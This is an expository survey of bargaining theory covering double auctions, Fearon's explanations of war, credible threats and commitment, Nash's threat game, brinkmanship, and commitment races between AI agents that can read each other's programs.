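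The loss also depends on how fallbacks are distributed. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss need not exceed half the surplus if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, which here means that the two sides' median fallbacks add up to less than 1.

### Worse equilibria

The linear equilibrium is the best case for the double auction, but the rules don't require agents to play it. According to *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), the game with uniform types has two other infinite families of equilibria, with efficiency ranging from the best possible down to zero.

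In one simple equilibrium, each agent reports 0.5 if its fallback is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Neither can do better against the other's rule. They split the pie equally a quarter of the time and otherwise reach no deal, losing 25% of the surplus overall. If they instead expect a split of 0.9 to 0.1, they reach a deal only 9% of the time and lose 73% of the surplus. The chilling-effect equilibrium, in which both report 1 and never agree, is also possible.

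People seem to avoid the worst equilibria. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade and roughly followed the linear equilibrium. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two further experiments in which individuals' asks and bids over 50 rounds agreed well with the equilibrium Chatterjee and Samuelson predicted. This is some evidence for using the linear equilibrium as a benchmark, at least for practised human bargainers.

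### Fearon's explanation of war

In the double auction, a failed deal leaves the agents where they started, but other failures destroy value, and war is the standard example. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why two rational states would ever fight, given that both would do better to agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses of fighting.

Suppose two states dispute a territory of size 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would cost the states cA and cB respectively. Their disagreement payoffs are p − cA and 1 − p − cB, which add up to 1 − cA − cB. The surplus from a peaceful deal is the combined cost of the war, so it is always positive. In Fearon's example, the states can split $100 or fight at a cost of $20 each, with equal chances of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer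 any split that gives each more than $30.

If both states are sure that they would win, each values war at $80 and they cannot agree on a split. But Fearon argued that rational leaders with the same information should agree on the odds, so their disagreement must come from private information, such as secret plans or weapons. Mistakes about how much the other side would suffer to get its way must also come from private information. Both sides could avoid the war by sharing what they know, so the remaining question is why they don't.

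The two sides keep their fallbacks private because each also wants a good deal. The trade-off is clearest in a model where A makes a demand and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.5 and its cost of fighting, cA, is 0.1, and A believes that B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4. B will accept a demand of 0.5 whatever its cost. But A's expected payoff is highest, at about 0.56, if it demands 0.65, so it chooses that demand even though it leads to war 37.5% of the time and the lower demand would certainly have avoided war.

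Whether war follows depends on B's cost, which A can't see. This is one reason *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The article argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient.

The risk of war stays the same even if B can tell A how much it would lose by fighting before A decides what to demand. If A demanded less after hearing that B was willing to fight, every type of B would claim to be willing, including those that would give in, so A learns nothing from the announcement. An announcement can carry information if making it requires a sacrifice or risk that a less determined state would not accept, but Fearon notes that signals of this kind, such as mobilizing troops, may themselves create a risk of war.

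The incentive to exaggerate also makes true warnings less useful. On 18 July 1914, the German foreign secretary wrote that some "blustering" from St. Petersburg was certain. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders expected Russia to make such a threat whether or not it would fight, so the warning barely changed their beliefs.

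Sometimes a state has a reason to hide its strength instead. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

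The risk of failure depends on which facts are private. In the numerical example, only B's cost is private, and A can guarantee peace by making a single safe demand that B will accept whatever its cost. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay applied the methods of Myerson and Satterthwaite to war and found that uncertainty about strength is more dangerous than uncertainty about cost. When strength is private and the cost of fighting is low enough, no procedure that lets each side reject the final terms can guarantee peace.

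Fearon gave two other explanations for war between rational states. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal (a commitment problem) or, less plausibly in his view, they may be fighting over something they can't divide. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) applies all three explanations to advanced AI systems and warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. Clifton considers indivisible stakes the least likely cause, because two systems that trusted the same simulator could use a simulated war to decide who gets the prize.

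The main objection to explaining war by private information is that fighting often continues long after each side has learned what the other was hiding. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that 39 of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years, although both sides usually understand each other's strength and determination after a few years. Fearon himself later observed, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, that in a great many wars the leaders don't seriously bargain while they fight.

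Powell also argues that the standard models don't fit 1939. In those models, a state that knows exactly what its opponent would accept always prefers to concede it, however much that is, to avoid the losses of war. But Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and decided to fight as it became more confident about them. Powell doesn't deny that uncertainty shaped the 1930s, and private information could still explain the start of many conflicts. But if the parties can't trust each other to keep any deal, honest claims about their fallbacks won't prevent the conflict.

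## What makes a threat credible, and does credibility prevent stalemate?

Threats, like deals, depend on trust, because the target has to believe that the agent will do what it said. But carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. In the running example, agent 1 raised its share from 0.55 to 0.65 by threatening an action that would lower its own payoff by 0.1 and agent 2's by 0.3. Once the talks have failed, though, the threat can no longer win anything, and carrying it out would leave agent 1 with 0.1 instead of 0.2. If agent 2 reasons ahead, it will expect agent 1 not to carry out the threat, so it can ignore the threat and insist on its 0.45.

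A threat is credible if its target believes that the threatener would carry it out. Some threats are credible without any special effort. For example, a shop that threatens to match a rival's price cuts would want to match them anyway. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) focuses more on threats that nobody would want to carry out, either before or after the event. The threatener may still want to bind itself to such a threat, because it never has to act if the threat works. The more certain it is that defiance would be punished, the less likely the punishment is to happen. For the same reason, even a very large threat can deter, unless its size makes it hard to believe. An agent may then threaten a risk of harm instead, as in brinkmanship. Threats work this way only if the target hears them in time and is still free to give in.

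### Commitment, reputation and delegation

The most direct solution is a commitment, a step that binds an agent in advance to a demand or a threat. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so his limit really is $16,000, and the seller has to accept that or lose the sale.

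Contracts like this are weaker than they look because the seller can also bargain with the third party. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has its own reasons to refuse.

An agent can also stake its reputation. Suppose agent 1 will negotiate again later, with other opponents or the same one, and they will believe its threats only if it has always carried them out. Agent 1 loses 0.1 now by carrying out the threat and gains 0.1 in each later negotiation by being believed, so carrying it out is worthwhile if agent 1 expects more than one further negotiation of this kind. Schelling gives the example of an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen because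 it has to think about later accidents. But a reputation only works as a commitment if others can see both what the agent demanded and what it finally accepted.

The third method is to delegate the decision to someone with different instructions or different preferences. A negotiator whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months can't offer more. An agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat, and who loses nothing by doing so, will want to carry it out. Union leaders sometimes do something similar by persuading their members that anything below $2 would be a failure, so that the leaders couldn't accept less even if they wanted to.

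All of these methods require the target to know about the commitment, which gives the target some defences. Before the threat arrives, it can do what the threatener wants to prevent, or commit itself to doing it. It can also make itself unreachable, as when a kidnapper has no way to contact the family and demand a ransom. But as Schelling notes, the target needs to be stubborn or unavailable before the threatener commits itself. If the target ignores the message once the commitment is in place, it just brings about the harm.

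### Nash's threat game

In his 1953 threat game, Nash avoided the question of credibility by making threats binding, so that they fix the disagreement point. The remaining question is which threats the agents should choose.

The answer is simplest if utility is transferable, meaning that the agents can pass payoffs to each other one for one, for example as money. Let M be the largest total payoff they can reach together, and let d1 and d2 be the disagreement payoffs that their two threats would produce. Splitting the surplus equally gives agent 1

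d1 + (M − d1 − d2)/2 = (M + d1 − d2)/2

and gives agent 2 (M − d1 + d2)/2. Since M is fixed, the threats matter only through the difference d1 − d2. Agent 1 chooses the threat that makes this difference as large as possible, and agent 2 chooses the one that makes it as small as possible. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game. If the number of possible threats is finite, such a game has a value v, the difference that each agent can secure by choosing well, if necessary at random. The final payoffs are (M + v)/2 and (M − v)/2.

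In the running example, M is 1. Suppose now that agent 2 can attack as well, at a cost of 0.1 to itself and 0.2 to agent 1. The disagreement payoffs are then:

| | Agent 2 leaves quietly | Agent 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 leaves quietly | (0.2, 0.1), difference 0.1 | (0, 0), difference 0 |
| Agent 1 attacks | (0.1, −0.2), difference 0.3 | (−0.1, −0.3), difference 0.2 |

Each agent does better by threatening to attack, whatever the other threatens, because its attack would hurt the other more than itself. The value is therefore 0.2, and the agents split the pie 0.6 to 0.4. The threats move the split by only 0.05 but double the surplus lost in a stalemate, from 0.7 to 1.4. In Nash's game the agents never incur this loss, because both know everything and always reach a deal.

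A threat can also leave its target worse off than if the agents had never bargained. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a paper on how agents that cannot communicate might still settle on a compromise, gives an example with the following payoffs. The row player's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
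| b2 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

Without an agreement, the players would choose b2 and a2 and get 3 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by changing only its own action. If they bargained from that point, the Nash bargaining solution would give them 4 each. But the column player can threaten a3, which would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the row player's from 3 to −3. The row player's best response is still b2, so the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2).

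The best deals for the column player lie on the line between (4, 4) and (2, 5). Measured from (−3, 2), the gains on that line satisfy g1 + 2g2 = 11, and their product is largest at (5.5, 2.75). Treutlein gives these gains as the solution and compares them with the equilibrium payoffs of (3, 3), but the two pairs are on different scales. In the original payoffs, the solution is (2.5, 4.75), so the row player gets less than its equilibrium payoff of 3. Treutlein calls the row player "player 1" but assigns it the three column actions. That must be a slip, because (3, 3) would not be an equilibrium if the player with the first payoff chose the columns.

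Under one of the axioms Nash used to justify this solution, a player can never gain by having fewer threats to choose from, whereas Schelling's buyer gains by giving up the option of paying more. The difference arises because Nash's players can already bind themselves to any threat, so giving up options adds nothing, while the players in Schelling's examples find it hard to bind themselves.

Treutlein doubts that the threat point is the right baseline if agents can't bind themselves to harmful actions, and suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. But to refuse, they must be able to tell a threat from an ordinary offer, which depends on what would have happened by default. Threats may be easier to enforce in long relationships. Abreu and Pearce extended Nash's reasoning to repeated games in which players can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much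 less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game.

### When both sides commit

Credibility prevents stalemate if only one agent can commit itself, because the other agent sees the commitment and accepts what is left. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. In that culture, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, and the bargaining ends.

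Now suppose the two sides bargain by letter, and each is bound by a promise as soon as it signs. Each may sign a firm demand before the other's letter arrives. If the demands are incompatible, there is no deal, even though neither side has lied or misjudged the other's fallback.

Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's account into a formal theory of disagreement in 1982, and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen developed it further in 2008. In a simplified version of their argument, applied to the running example with no attacks, each agent can try to commit itself to a demand that leaves the other only its fallback, so agent 1 demands 0.9 and agent 2 demands 0.8. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the other. If only one succeeds, the other agent gives in. If neither succeeds, they split the surplus equally as before. If both succeed, there is no deal.

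Trying to commit, which succeeds with probability q, multiplies an agent's expected gain over its fallback by 1 + q whether or not the other agent tries. The gain rises from 0.35 to 0.35(1 + q) if the other doesn't try, and from 0.35(1 − q) to 0.35(1 − q)(1 + q) if it does. Both agents therefore try, and they miss the deal when both succeed, which happens with probability q². With q = 0.8, the talks fail 64% of the time and the agents' expected payoffs are only about 0.33 and 0.23, compared with 0.55 and 0.45 if neither could commit.

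More reliable commitments therefore make stalemate more likely here, except when commitments never fail (q = 1). In that case, if the other agent is sure to commit, an agent gains nothing by also trying to commit, so it may as well give in. At the other extreme, Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies players who are unlikely to remain bound by what they announced before the talks. As both players' power to commit falls to zero, the outcome approaches a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution.

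The example treats the strength of a commitment as a matter of luck. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), it depends on what the players demand. Two players announce their demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each can stick to its own or accept the other's offer, but accepting carries a penalty of k for every unit conceded. If both stick, they start again after a delay. A player facing an extreme demand gains so little from backing down that it is effectively committed, but if the demand is moderate, backing down can still be worthwhile.

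A high concession cost helps the player who has it. Suppose both players are equally patient, get nothing without a deal, and always find an agreement that is efficient for them, as people who know each other well might. Dutta shows that they then agree immediately, and that the ratio of player 2's share to player 1's is between k2/(1 + k1) and (1 + k2)/k1. If both costs are 1, player 1 gets between a third and two thirds of the pie. If both are 9, player 1 gets between 47% and 53%. If both are very large but player 1's is twice player 2's, player 1 gets about two thirds.

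Strangers may do worse. Dutta also considers players who ignore which demands they have already rejected, and finds equilibria in which they make incompatible demands for several rounds before they agree. If each round of delay destroys 10% of the value, this can last at most three rounds when both players' costs of backing down are 1, and at most 16 rounds when both are 9. After 16 rounds, less than a fifth of the value is left. So in Dutta's model, higher costs of backing down make the final split easier to predict but allow a longer deadlock before it.

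### A small chance of stubbornness

An agent may also be unsure whether the other can back down. Abreu and Gul's 2000 reputation model, which Dutta calls one of the two standard models of bargaining over time, includes a small probability that an agent is stubborn and will never accept less than its demand. A flexible agent can then gain by pretending to be stubborn.

Suppose two agents each demand 0.6 of a pie that loses 5% of its value with each day of delay, and they get nothing without a deal. Each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is stubborn. An agent that gives way gets 0.4, so it loses about 5% of 0.4, or 0.02, by waiting one more day. If the other gives way first, it gains 0.2. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other has at least a 10% chance of giving way each day. In equilibrium, both flexible agents randomise so that this chance is exactly 10%.

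On average, one of the agents gives way after about five days. An agent still holding out after 46 days must be stubborn, so the other gives way at once if it is flexible. If both are stubborn, which happens once in 10,000 cases, they never agree. The 1% chance of stubbornness does far more harm through delay than through this rare failure. A flexible agent expects only 0.4, as much as it would get by giving way on the first day, so delay destroys about a fifth of the pie.

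The delay is shorter if one agent makes a more modest demand. If agent 1 asks for only 0.5, agent 2 loses less by giving way, so a flexible agent 1 would have to give way more often to make waiting worthwhile for agent 2. Each day agent 1 holds out is therefore stronger evidence that it is stubborn. With the same 1% chance of stubbornness, agent 2 gives way immediately about 60% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, it does so about 94% of the time. In the full model, where agents choose which demand to be stubborn about, this pressure towards moderation removes the delay altogether as stubborn agents become very rare. Reputation is therefore a serious cause of stalemate mainly when truly inflexible opponents are fairly common or agents can't choose what to be stubborn about.

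### When agents can't see each other's claims clearly

In the models so far, each agent knows exactly what the other is demanding. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) drops this assumption and finds that conflict can follow even if both sides know each other's preferences perfectly. A claimant takes some amount x of a pie of size 1. A responder sees only a noisy signal of x and either accepts and gets 1 − x, or rejects and leaves both with nothing. Wolitzky's examples include a state that builds on disputed islands and a factory whose emissions a regulator can't measure exactly.

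If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than the whole pie, and the responder would be better off rejecting. So in equilibrium the responder must sometimes reject. It accepts only if the signal is below a cutoff, and the claimant takes exactly the whole pie, which leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting. In other equilibria, the claimant always takes too much and the responder always rejects.

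Both players would gain if the claimant took slightly less and the responder knew it. But the responder can't see such a small concession, so it would lower the risk of rejection by too little to be worth making. Announcing the concession wouldn't help either, since every claimant would announce a low claim.

The risk of conflict depends on how noisy the signal is. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Wolitzky's equilibrium condition gives a 38% chance of agreement. The chance rises to 70% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and to about 95% with 0.1. (The article gives the 70% figure for a variance of 0.5, but at that variance the condition gives about 56%.)

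When the players meet repeatedly and both can see the signal, the responder can deter aggressive claims by fighting whenever the signal crosses a threshold, provided the signal is informative enough. If only the responder sees the signal, this kind of deterrence is impossible for a large class of strategies. Wolitzky also considers a version in which one rejection leads to permanent conflict. The probability that the players have ended up in conflict then approaches 1 over time, even if the risk in any single period is small.

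Clearer claims reduce conflict in this model. But when the players take turns making claims, a player does better if its opponent sees its claims clearly and it sees its opponent's claims less clearly. Wolitzky compares such a player to a firm with skilled lawyers, who write clear contracts, and a busy chief executive, who pays little attention to counteroffers.

### Agents that can inspect each other

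People can rarely prove what they would do if talks failed. Software agents might be able to, because another agent could read their code or examine how their developers trained them. Such inspection would expose many exaggerations. An agent could no longer claim to have a rival offer that isn't in its records, or threaten an attack that its program would never carry out. But inspection would also make real commitments easier, which would make the problem of the crossing letters more likely.

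DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how such agents might bargain. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information of the kind that Fearon blamed for war. Each agent bargains through a program that sets its demands and what it will do if the talks fail. The program can take the other agent's program into account. Before the bargaining starts, each agent can commit to a program or limit its later choice of program. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends when each agent knows which program the other has chosen.

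In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other agent's program would eventually accept that demand. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50% and fights if they disagree. Two agents with this program could settle on an equal split. But if the other agent insists on 60%, they fight, even though each can read the other's program and see what it will do. Reading the code helps only while at least one agent can still change its mind or has a program that allows for incompatible demands.

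Each agent might therefore try to commit first, before it learns what the other has done. Researchers call this a commitment race. Agents in such a race may commit hastily, with little idea of what the other will demand. Programs that respond to each other can reduce this pressure, because an agent no longer has to choose between making an unconditional demand and giving in to whoever committed first. It could, for example, use a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash.

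But this solution invites a higher demand. If agent 1 knows that agent 2's program gives way when demands clash, agent 1 should write a program that demands more from such opponents. The same applies if agent 2 looks at agent 1's program before choosing its own. Agent 1 might instruct its program to demand 0.9 from anyone who has looked, which leaves agent 2 with only its fallback of 0.1. If agent 2 instead commits to demanding 0.45 without looking, it gets 0.45 if the demands are compatible and 0.1 if they aren't. Not looking is therefore better if there is any chance that the demands are compatible.

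Threats make this gamble more dangerous but don't necessarily deter agents from taking it. In the earlier example where both agents threaten to attack, a stalemate would leave agent 2 with −0.3. If agent 2 looks first, agent 1 can demand the whole pie, and agent 2 would rather accept nothing than be attacked. If agent 2 commits itself to 0.45 without looking, it expects to do better than nothing as long as the chance of compatible demands is above 40%. It would therefore accept a risk of almost 60% that both agents carry out their threats.

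Schelling similarly observed that an agent known to be unreachable by letter may have an advantage, because the other side's commitment can't deter it. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent may close its channel to show the other side that committing early would not influence it. If both agents do this, neither learns about a clash until it is too late.

### Would advanced agents coordinate anyway?

Most of the theory described so far predicts a Nash equilibrium, and many equilibria involve no stalemate. In the demand game, for example, every efficient split is an equilibrium. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium and considers this one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining. The agents in DiGiovanni's model may be wrong about each other's commitments.

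This possibility is worth taking seriously. Agents usually reach an equilibrium by learning what the others do, but here each agent has a reason to avoid learning about the other before committing itself. An agent's past behaviour also may not predict what it will do now, because its earlier decisions depended on what it then believed about others, and it may have made them when much less was at stake or when a court could enforce agreements.

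Even if two agents are highly capable, one may think its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff. One reply is that such agents will reason in similar ways, so each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. But agents that share a general theory of rational choice may still describe the problem differently or give weight to different evidence. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that greater intelligence doesn't remove this difficulty, because more than one starting belief and more than one rule for dividing a surplus can be reasonable. If the agents try to agree on a common rule first, they face another bargaining problem, since each rule favours one of them.

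Torges takes some evidence from the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Western university students offered 42 to 48% on average, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57%. This suggests that different upbringings produce different ideas of an acceptable offer, and separately trained AI systems might differ in a similar way. The comparison is loose, however, because two AI systems could have much more similar training than people from different societies, or they could learn from earlier failures to reach a deal with each other.

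Torges also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which sufficiently reasonable agents discuss what a fair bargaining rule would be and agree on one. The argument for stalemate doesn't rule this out. But the agents would have to start this discussion before committing themselves, and Torges doubts that AI development will reliably select for agents that do.

The case for transparency is strongest when agents disagree about facts. If agent 2 can confirm that agent 1's fallback is 0.2, agent 1 can't gain by claiming 0.4, and the two don't miss a deal over a false claim. Inspection may also allow arrangements that ordinary bargainers can't make, such as safe Pareto improvements, which change how the agents bargain so that neither ends up worse off than it otherwise would. But when the agents disagree about who should give way, transparency makes firm demands more effective and so gives each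 agent more reason to commit early. The timing of the inspection then matters as much as its accuracy, because an agent that can examine the other's program only after both have committed to incompatible demands will learn of the stalemate too late to prevent it.

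## How does brinkmanship turn a threat into a risk of disaster?

Schelling called brinkmanship a "threat that leaves something to chance". The agent starts something that could get out of hand, because nobody would believe a threat to cause a disaster on purpose. Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, quotes Schelling's summary: "The risk is intended, but not the disaster."

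Schelling compared the two sides to climbers who share a rope near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But if the ground is loose and the wind is strong, one climber can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. The threat works only if there is a real chance of an accident, since a climber on firm ground in still air could choose not to fall.

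The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. The blockade was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but it brought armed ships from both sides into contact, and neither leader fully controlled his forces. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, describe brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The risk has to be high enough to make the other side give way, but low enough for the side making the threat to tolerate.

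### Critical risk

Suppose an agent gets c if it concedes, h if the other side concedes, and −K if disaster strikes. If it can win by accepting a probability r of disaster, standing firm gives it an expected payoff of

(1 − r)h − rK.

This is at least as good as conceding if

r ≤ (h − c)/(h + K).

The right-hand side is the agent's critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which it still prefers standing firm to conceding. With c = 0.3, h = 0.7 and K = 9.3, the critical risk is 0.4/10, or 4%. If the worst outcome were an ordinary stalemate worth nothing, K would be zero and the critical risk would be about 57%.

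Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, uses the same formula to define a state's resolve. Under this definition, the state that cares more about the dispute will accept more risk, even if a war would be equally terrible for both, so two nuclear arsenals don't simply cancel each other out.

An agent wants its critical risk to look higher than it is. It can claim that conceding would hurt it more than it really would, for example because its supporters would punish it. If the opponent believes that c is 0.1 rather than 0.3, the agent's critical risk appears to be 6%. The agent can also understate what it would suffer in a disaster. If the opponent believes that K is 4.3 rather than 9.3, the agent's critical risk appears to be 8%. An opponent whose own critical risk is 5% would then expect to lose, although it would really win. Alternatively,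 the agent can lower the opponent's critical risk by overstating the harm a disaster would do to the opponent. If an opponent with the same payoffs believes that this harm would be 19.3 rather than 9.3, it will accept a risk of only 2%.

### Zeuthen's rule

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen used a similar ratio to decide which of two bargainers should concede next. For each bargainer, the ratio is the loss from accepting the other's offer divided by the loss from failed talks, with both losses measured against getting its own demand. The bargainer with the lower ratio, and so the lower tolerance for risk, concedes.

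In the running example, with fallbacks of 0.2 and 0.1, suppose that agent 1 demands 0.75 and agent 2 demands 0.6. Agent 1 would lose 0.35 by accepting 0.4 and 0.55 if the talks failed, so its critical risk is 0.35/0.55, or about 64%. Agent 2 would also lose 0.35 by accepting agent 1's demand, but only 0.5 if the talks failed, so its critical risk is 70%. Agent 1 concedes because its critical risk is lower, and it must reduce its demand to just under 0.7 before it is agent 2's turn to concede.

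If both agents keep following this rule, they arrive at the Nash bargaining solution, 0.55 to 0.45. The agent with the lower critical risk is always the one whose proposal gives the smaller product of gains. Here agent 1's proposal gives 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.0825 and agent 2's gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each concession has to produce a larger product than the other side's proposal, so the agents move towards the deal with the largest product.

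The rule is as easy to exploit as the split formula. If agent 1 convinces agent 2 that its fallback is 0.4, agent 1 appears to lose nothing by rejecting an offer of 0.4. Its critical risk then appears to be 100%, so agent 2 has to concede, and agent 1 gets 0.65 when the concessions end.

### How risk accumulates

A small risk becomes a large one if the agents keep taking it. If each round of a standoff carries a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of disaster within 20 rounds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

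An agent with a critical risk of 4% can reach this point without making any single choice that looks reckless. In each round, it may expect the other side to give way after one more, which would make a further 2% risk worth accepting. If the other side doesn't give way, the agent faces the same choice again, because the risk it has already survived no longer counts. But if it had known at the start that winning would take 20 rounds, it would have conceded, because holding out that long has an expected payoff of about −2.6, compared with 0.3 for conceding at once.

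Suppose instead that each side decides in advance how much cumulative risk it will accept. If agent 1's limit is 4% and agent 2's is 10%, agent 1 gives way when the cumulative risk reaches 4%, unless the disaster has already happened. The chance of disaster is therefore 4%, the lower of the two limits. Powell compares this to an auction in which the higher bidder wins but both bidders pay the lower bid.

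A bluff adds no risk by itself. If agent 1 claims that it will go to 20% but still gives way at 4%, the chance of disaster remains 4%. If agent 2 believes the claim and gives way early, the chance falls. A binding commitment to hold out longer can add risk. If agent 1 binds itself to a limit of 8%, the chance of disaster doubles to 8%, and agent 1 still loses. If it binds itself to 12%, it outlasts agent 2, but the chance of disaster rises to 10%. With the payoffs above, winning at that risk is worth −0.3 to agent 1, so it would make this commitment only if it expected agent 2 to give way much sooner.

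### When neither side knows the other's resolve

If both sides know who has more resolve, there should be no crisis. The less resolute side can't win, and holding out would only expose it to risk, so it gives way at the start. In Powell's model, crises happen only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one. The risk is low when either side seems clearly weaker, and rises as the two become harder to tell apart.

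States in this model usually stop well short of their critical risk, because critical risk is calculated as if victory were certain. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10%, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. An agent with payoffs of 0.3 for conceding, 0.7 for winning and −9.3 for disaster would accept a 2% risk if the other side were sure to give way afterwards. But if the agent plans to concede should the other side hold out for one more round, it would accept that risk only if it thought the other side was at least 49% likely to give way in that round.

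A reputation for toughness makes a state push somewhat harder and makes the other side hold out for less time. Since both resolve and reputation affect how long a state holds out, a less resolute state with a tougher reputation can outlast a more resolute one. In an earlier model, two states take turns to escalate or back down, and each knows only its own resolve. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. Powell also warns that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable, although there would be no crisis if the balance of resolve were completely clear.

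The same reasoning applies to protection against a disaster. In the example, cutting K from 9.3 to 4.3 doubles the agent's critical risk from 4% to 8%. If the agent's critical risk was lower than the other side's, the other side now faces up to twice the risk without being any better protected. Powell argued that unless American missile defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons hitting the United States, because its leaders would be willing to push harder in a crisis. This holds even if the leaders don't overestimate their defences.

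Powell reports that in the model from Nalebuff's (1986) *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, the speed at which a crisis becomes dangerous doesn't change the equilibrium risk. If the danger grows twice as fast, both sides drop out sooner, because they care about how much risk they run, not how long they hold out. Both Nalebuff's and Powell's models leave out some choices that a real state would have. In Powell's, states choose only when to quit and can't slow a crisis down. Standard accounts of brinkmanship also give military strength almost no role. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) adds a trade-off between using more force and running more risk, and finds that a challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to have greater resolve.

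Resolve also depends on what happens after the crisis. In Hwang's model, one side makes a new offer in every period and the other can reject it. Accepting a bad offer reveals weakness and leads to more bad offers, so the side receiving the offers often refuses and brinkmanship tends to fail. The prospect of future demands lowers c. If conceding now also reduces the agent's payoff from later negotiations by 0.2, its critical risk rises from 4% to 6% without any bluffing.

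### Brinkmanship over the terms of a deal

In these crisis models one side wins and the other loses. In most bargaining the sides can also compromise, and a risk of disaster might push them to do so. Herrera, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise*, tested this idea with a model based on cases such as Brexit and fights over the US debt ceiling. In each period, two parties accept or reject a random proposal. If either rejects it, there is a small chance of a crisis that is worse for both than any deal or further delay. If no crisis occurs, they wait for the next proposal.

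The threat of a crisis always makes agreement more likely in each period. Whether the parties benefit depends only on the probability of agreement, λ. If an immediate deal is worth 1 to the average party, their average payoff is

1 − λ + λ².

This falls as λ rises from 0 to 1/2, then increases as λ rises further. So if the parties would otherwise agree less than half the time, a small threat hurts them on average, even though that is when they might seem to need one most.

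In one of the article's numerical cases, patient parties agree only about 10% of the time without brinkmanship, and their average payoff is 0.91. If each rejection carries a 1% chance of crisis, the formulas give an agreement rate of about 15%, a 5% chance that the negotiations end in a crisis, and a lower average payoff of 0.87. Patient parties reject most proposals because they lose little by waiting, so they gain little from a faster deal. With impatient parties, who already agree 62% of the time, even a 10% chance of crisis after each rejection raises the average payoff slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79.

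One party may want to use brinkmanship even when it hurts the two parties on average. In the patient case, suppose that a crisis would mean a loss of 0.2 for party 1 and 0.8 for party 0. With the 1% threat, party 1's expected payoff rises from 0.91 to about 1.02, while party 0's falls to about 0.72. Party 1 gains because the deals shift in its favour by more than enough to offset its share of the added risk. Herrera and colleagues take the size of the threat as given and assume that it is small, so their result doesn't show how much risk such a party would choose to create.

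In Rasmusen's model, the players set the risk by choosing how tough to be. In the simplest example, with two players, each player's share is its own toughness divided by the total, and the probability of breakdown is the total divided by 12. If both chose zero, they would split the pie equally at no risk. In equilibrium each chooses 3, so they still split it equally but lose it half the time. With more players, each one loses less from a breakdown, and the chance of breakdown rises to 67% with three players and 90% with ten.

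Those high figures depend on the numbers chosen for the example. If the risk stays low at first and then rises steeply, breakdown can be arbitrarily rare. If breakdown only causes delay, patient players become much tougher, and failure in any one round becomes almost certain.

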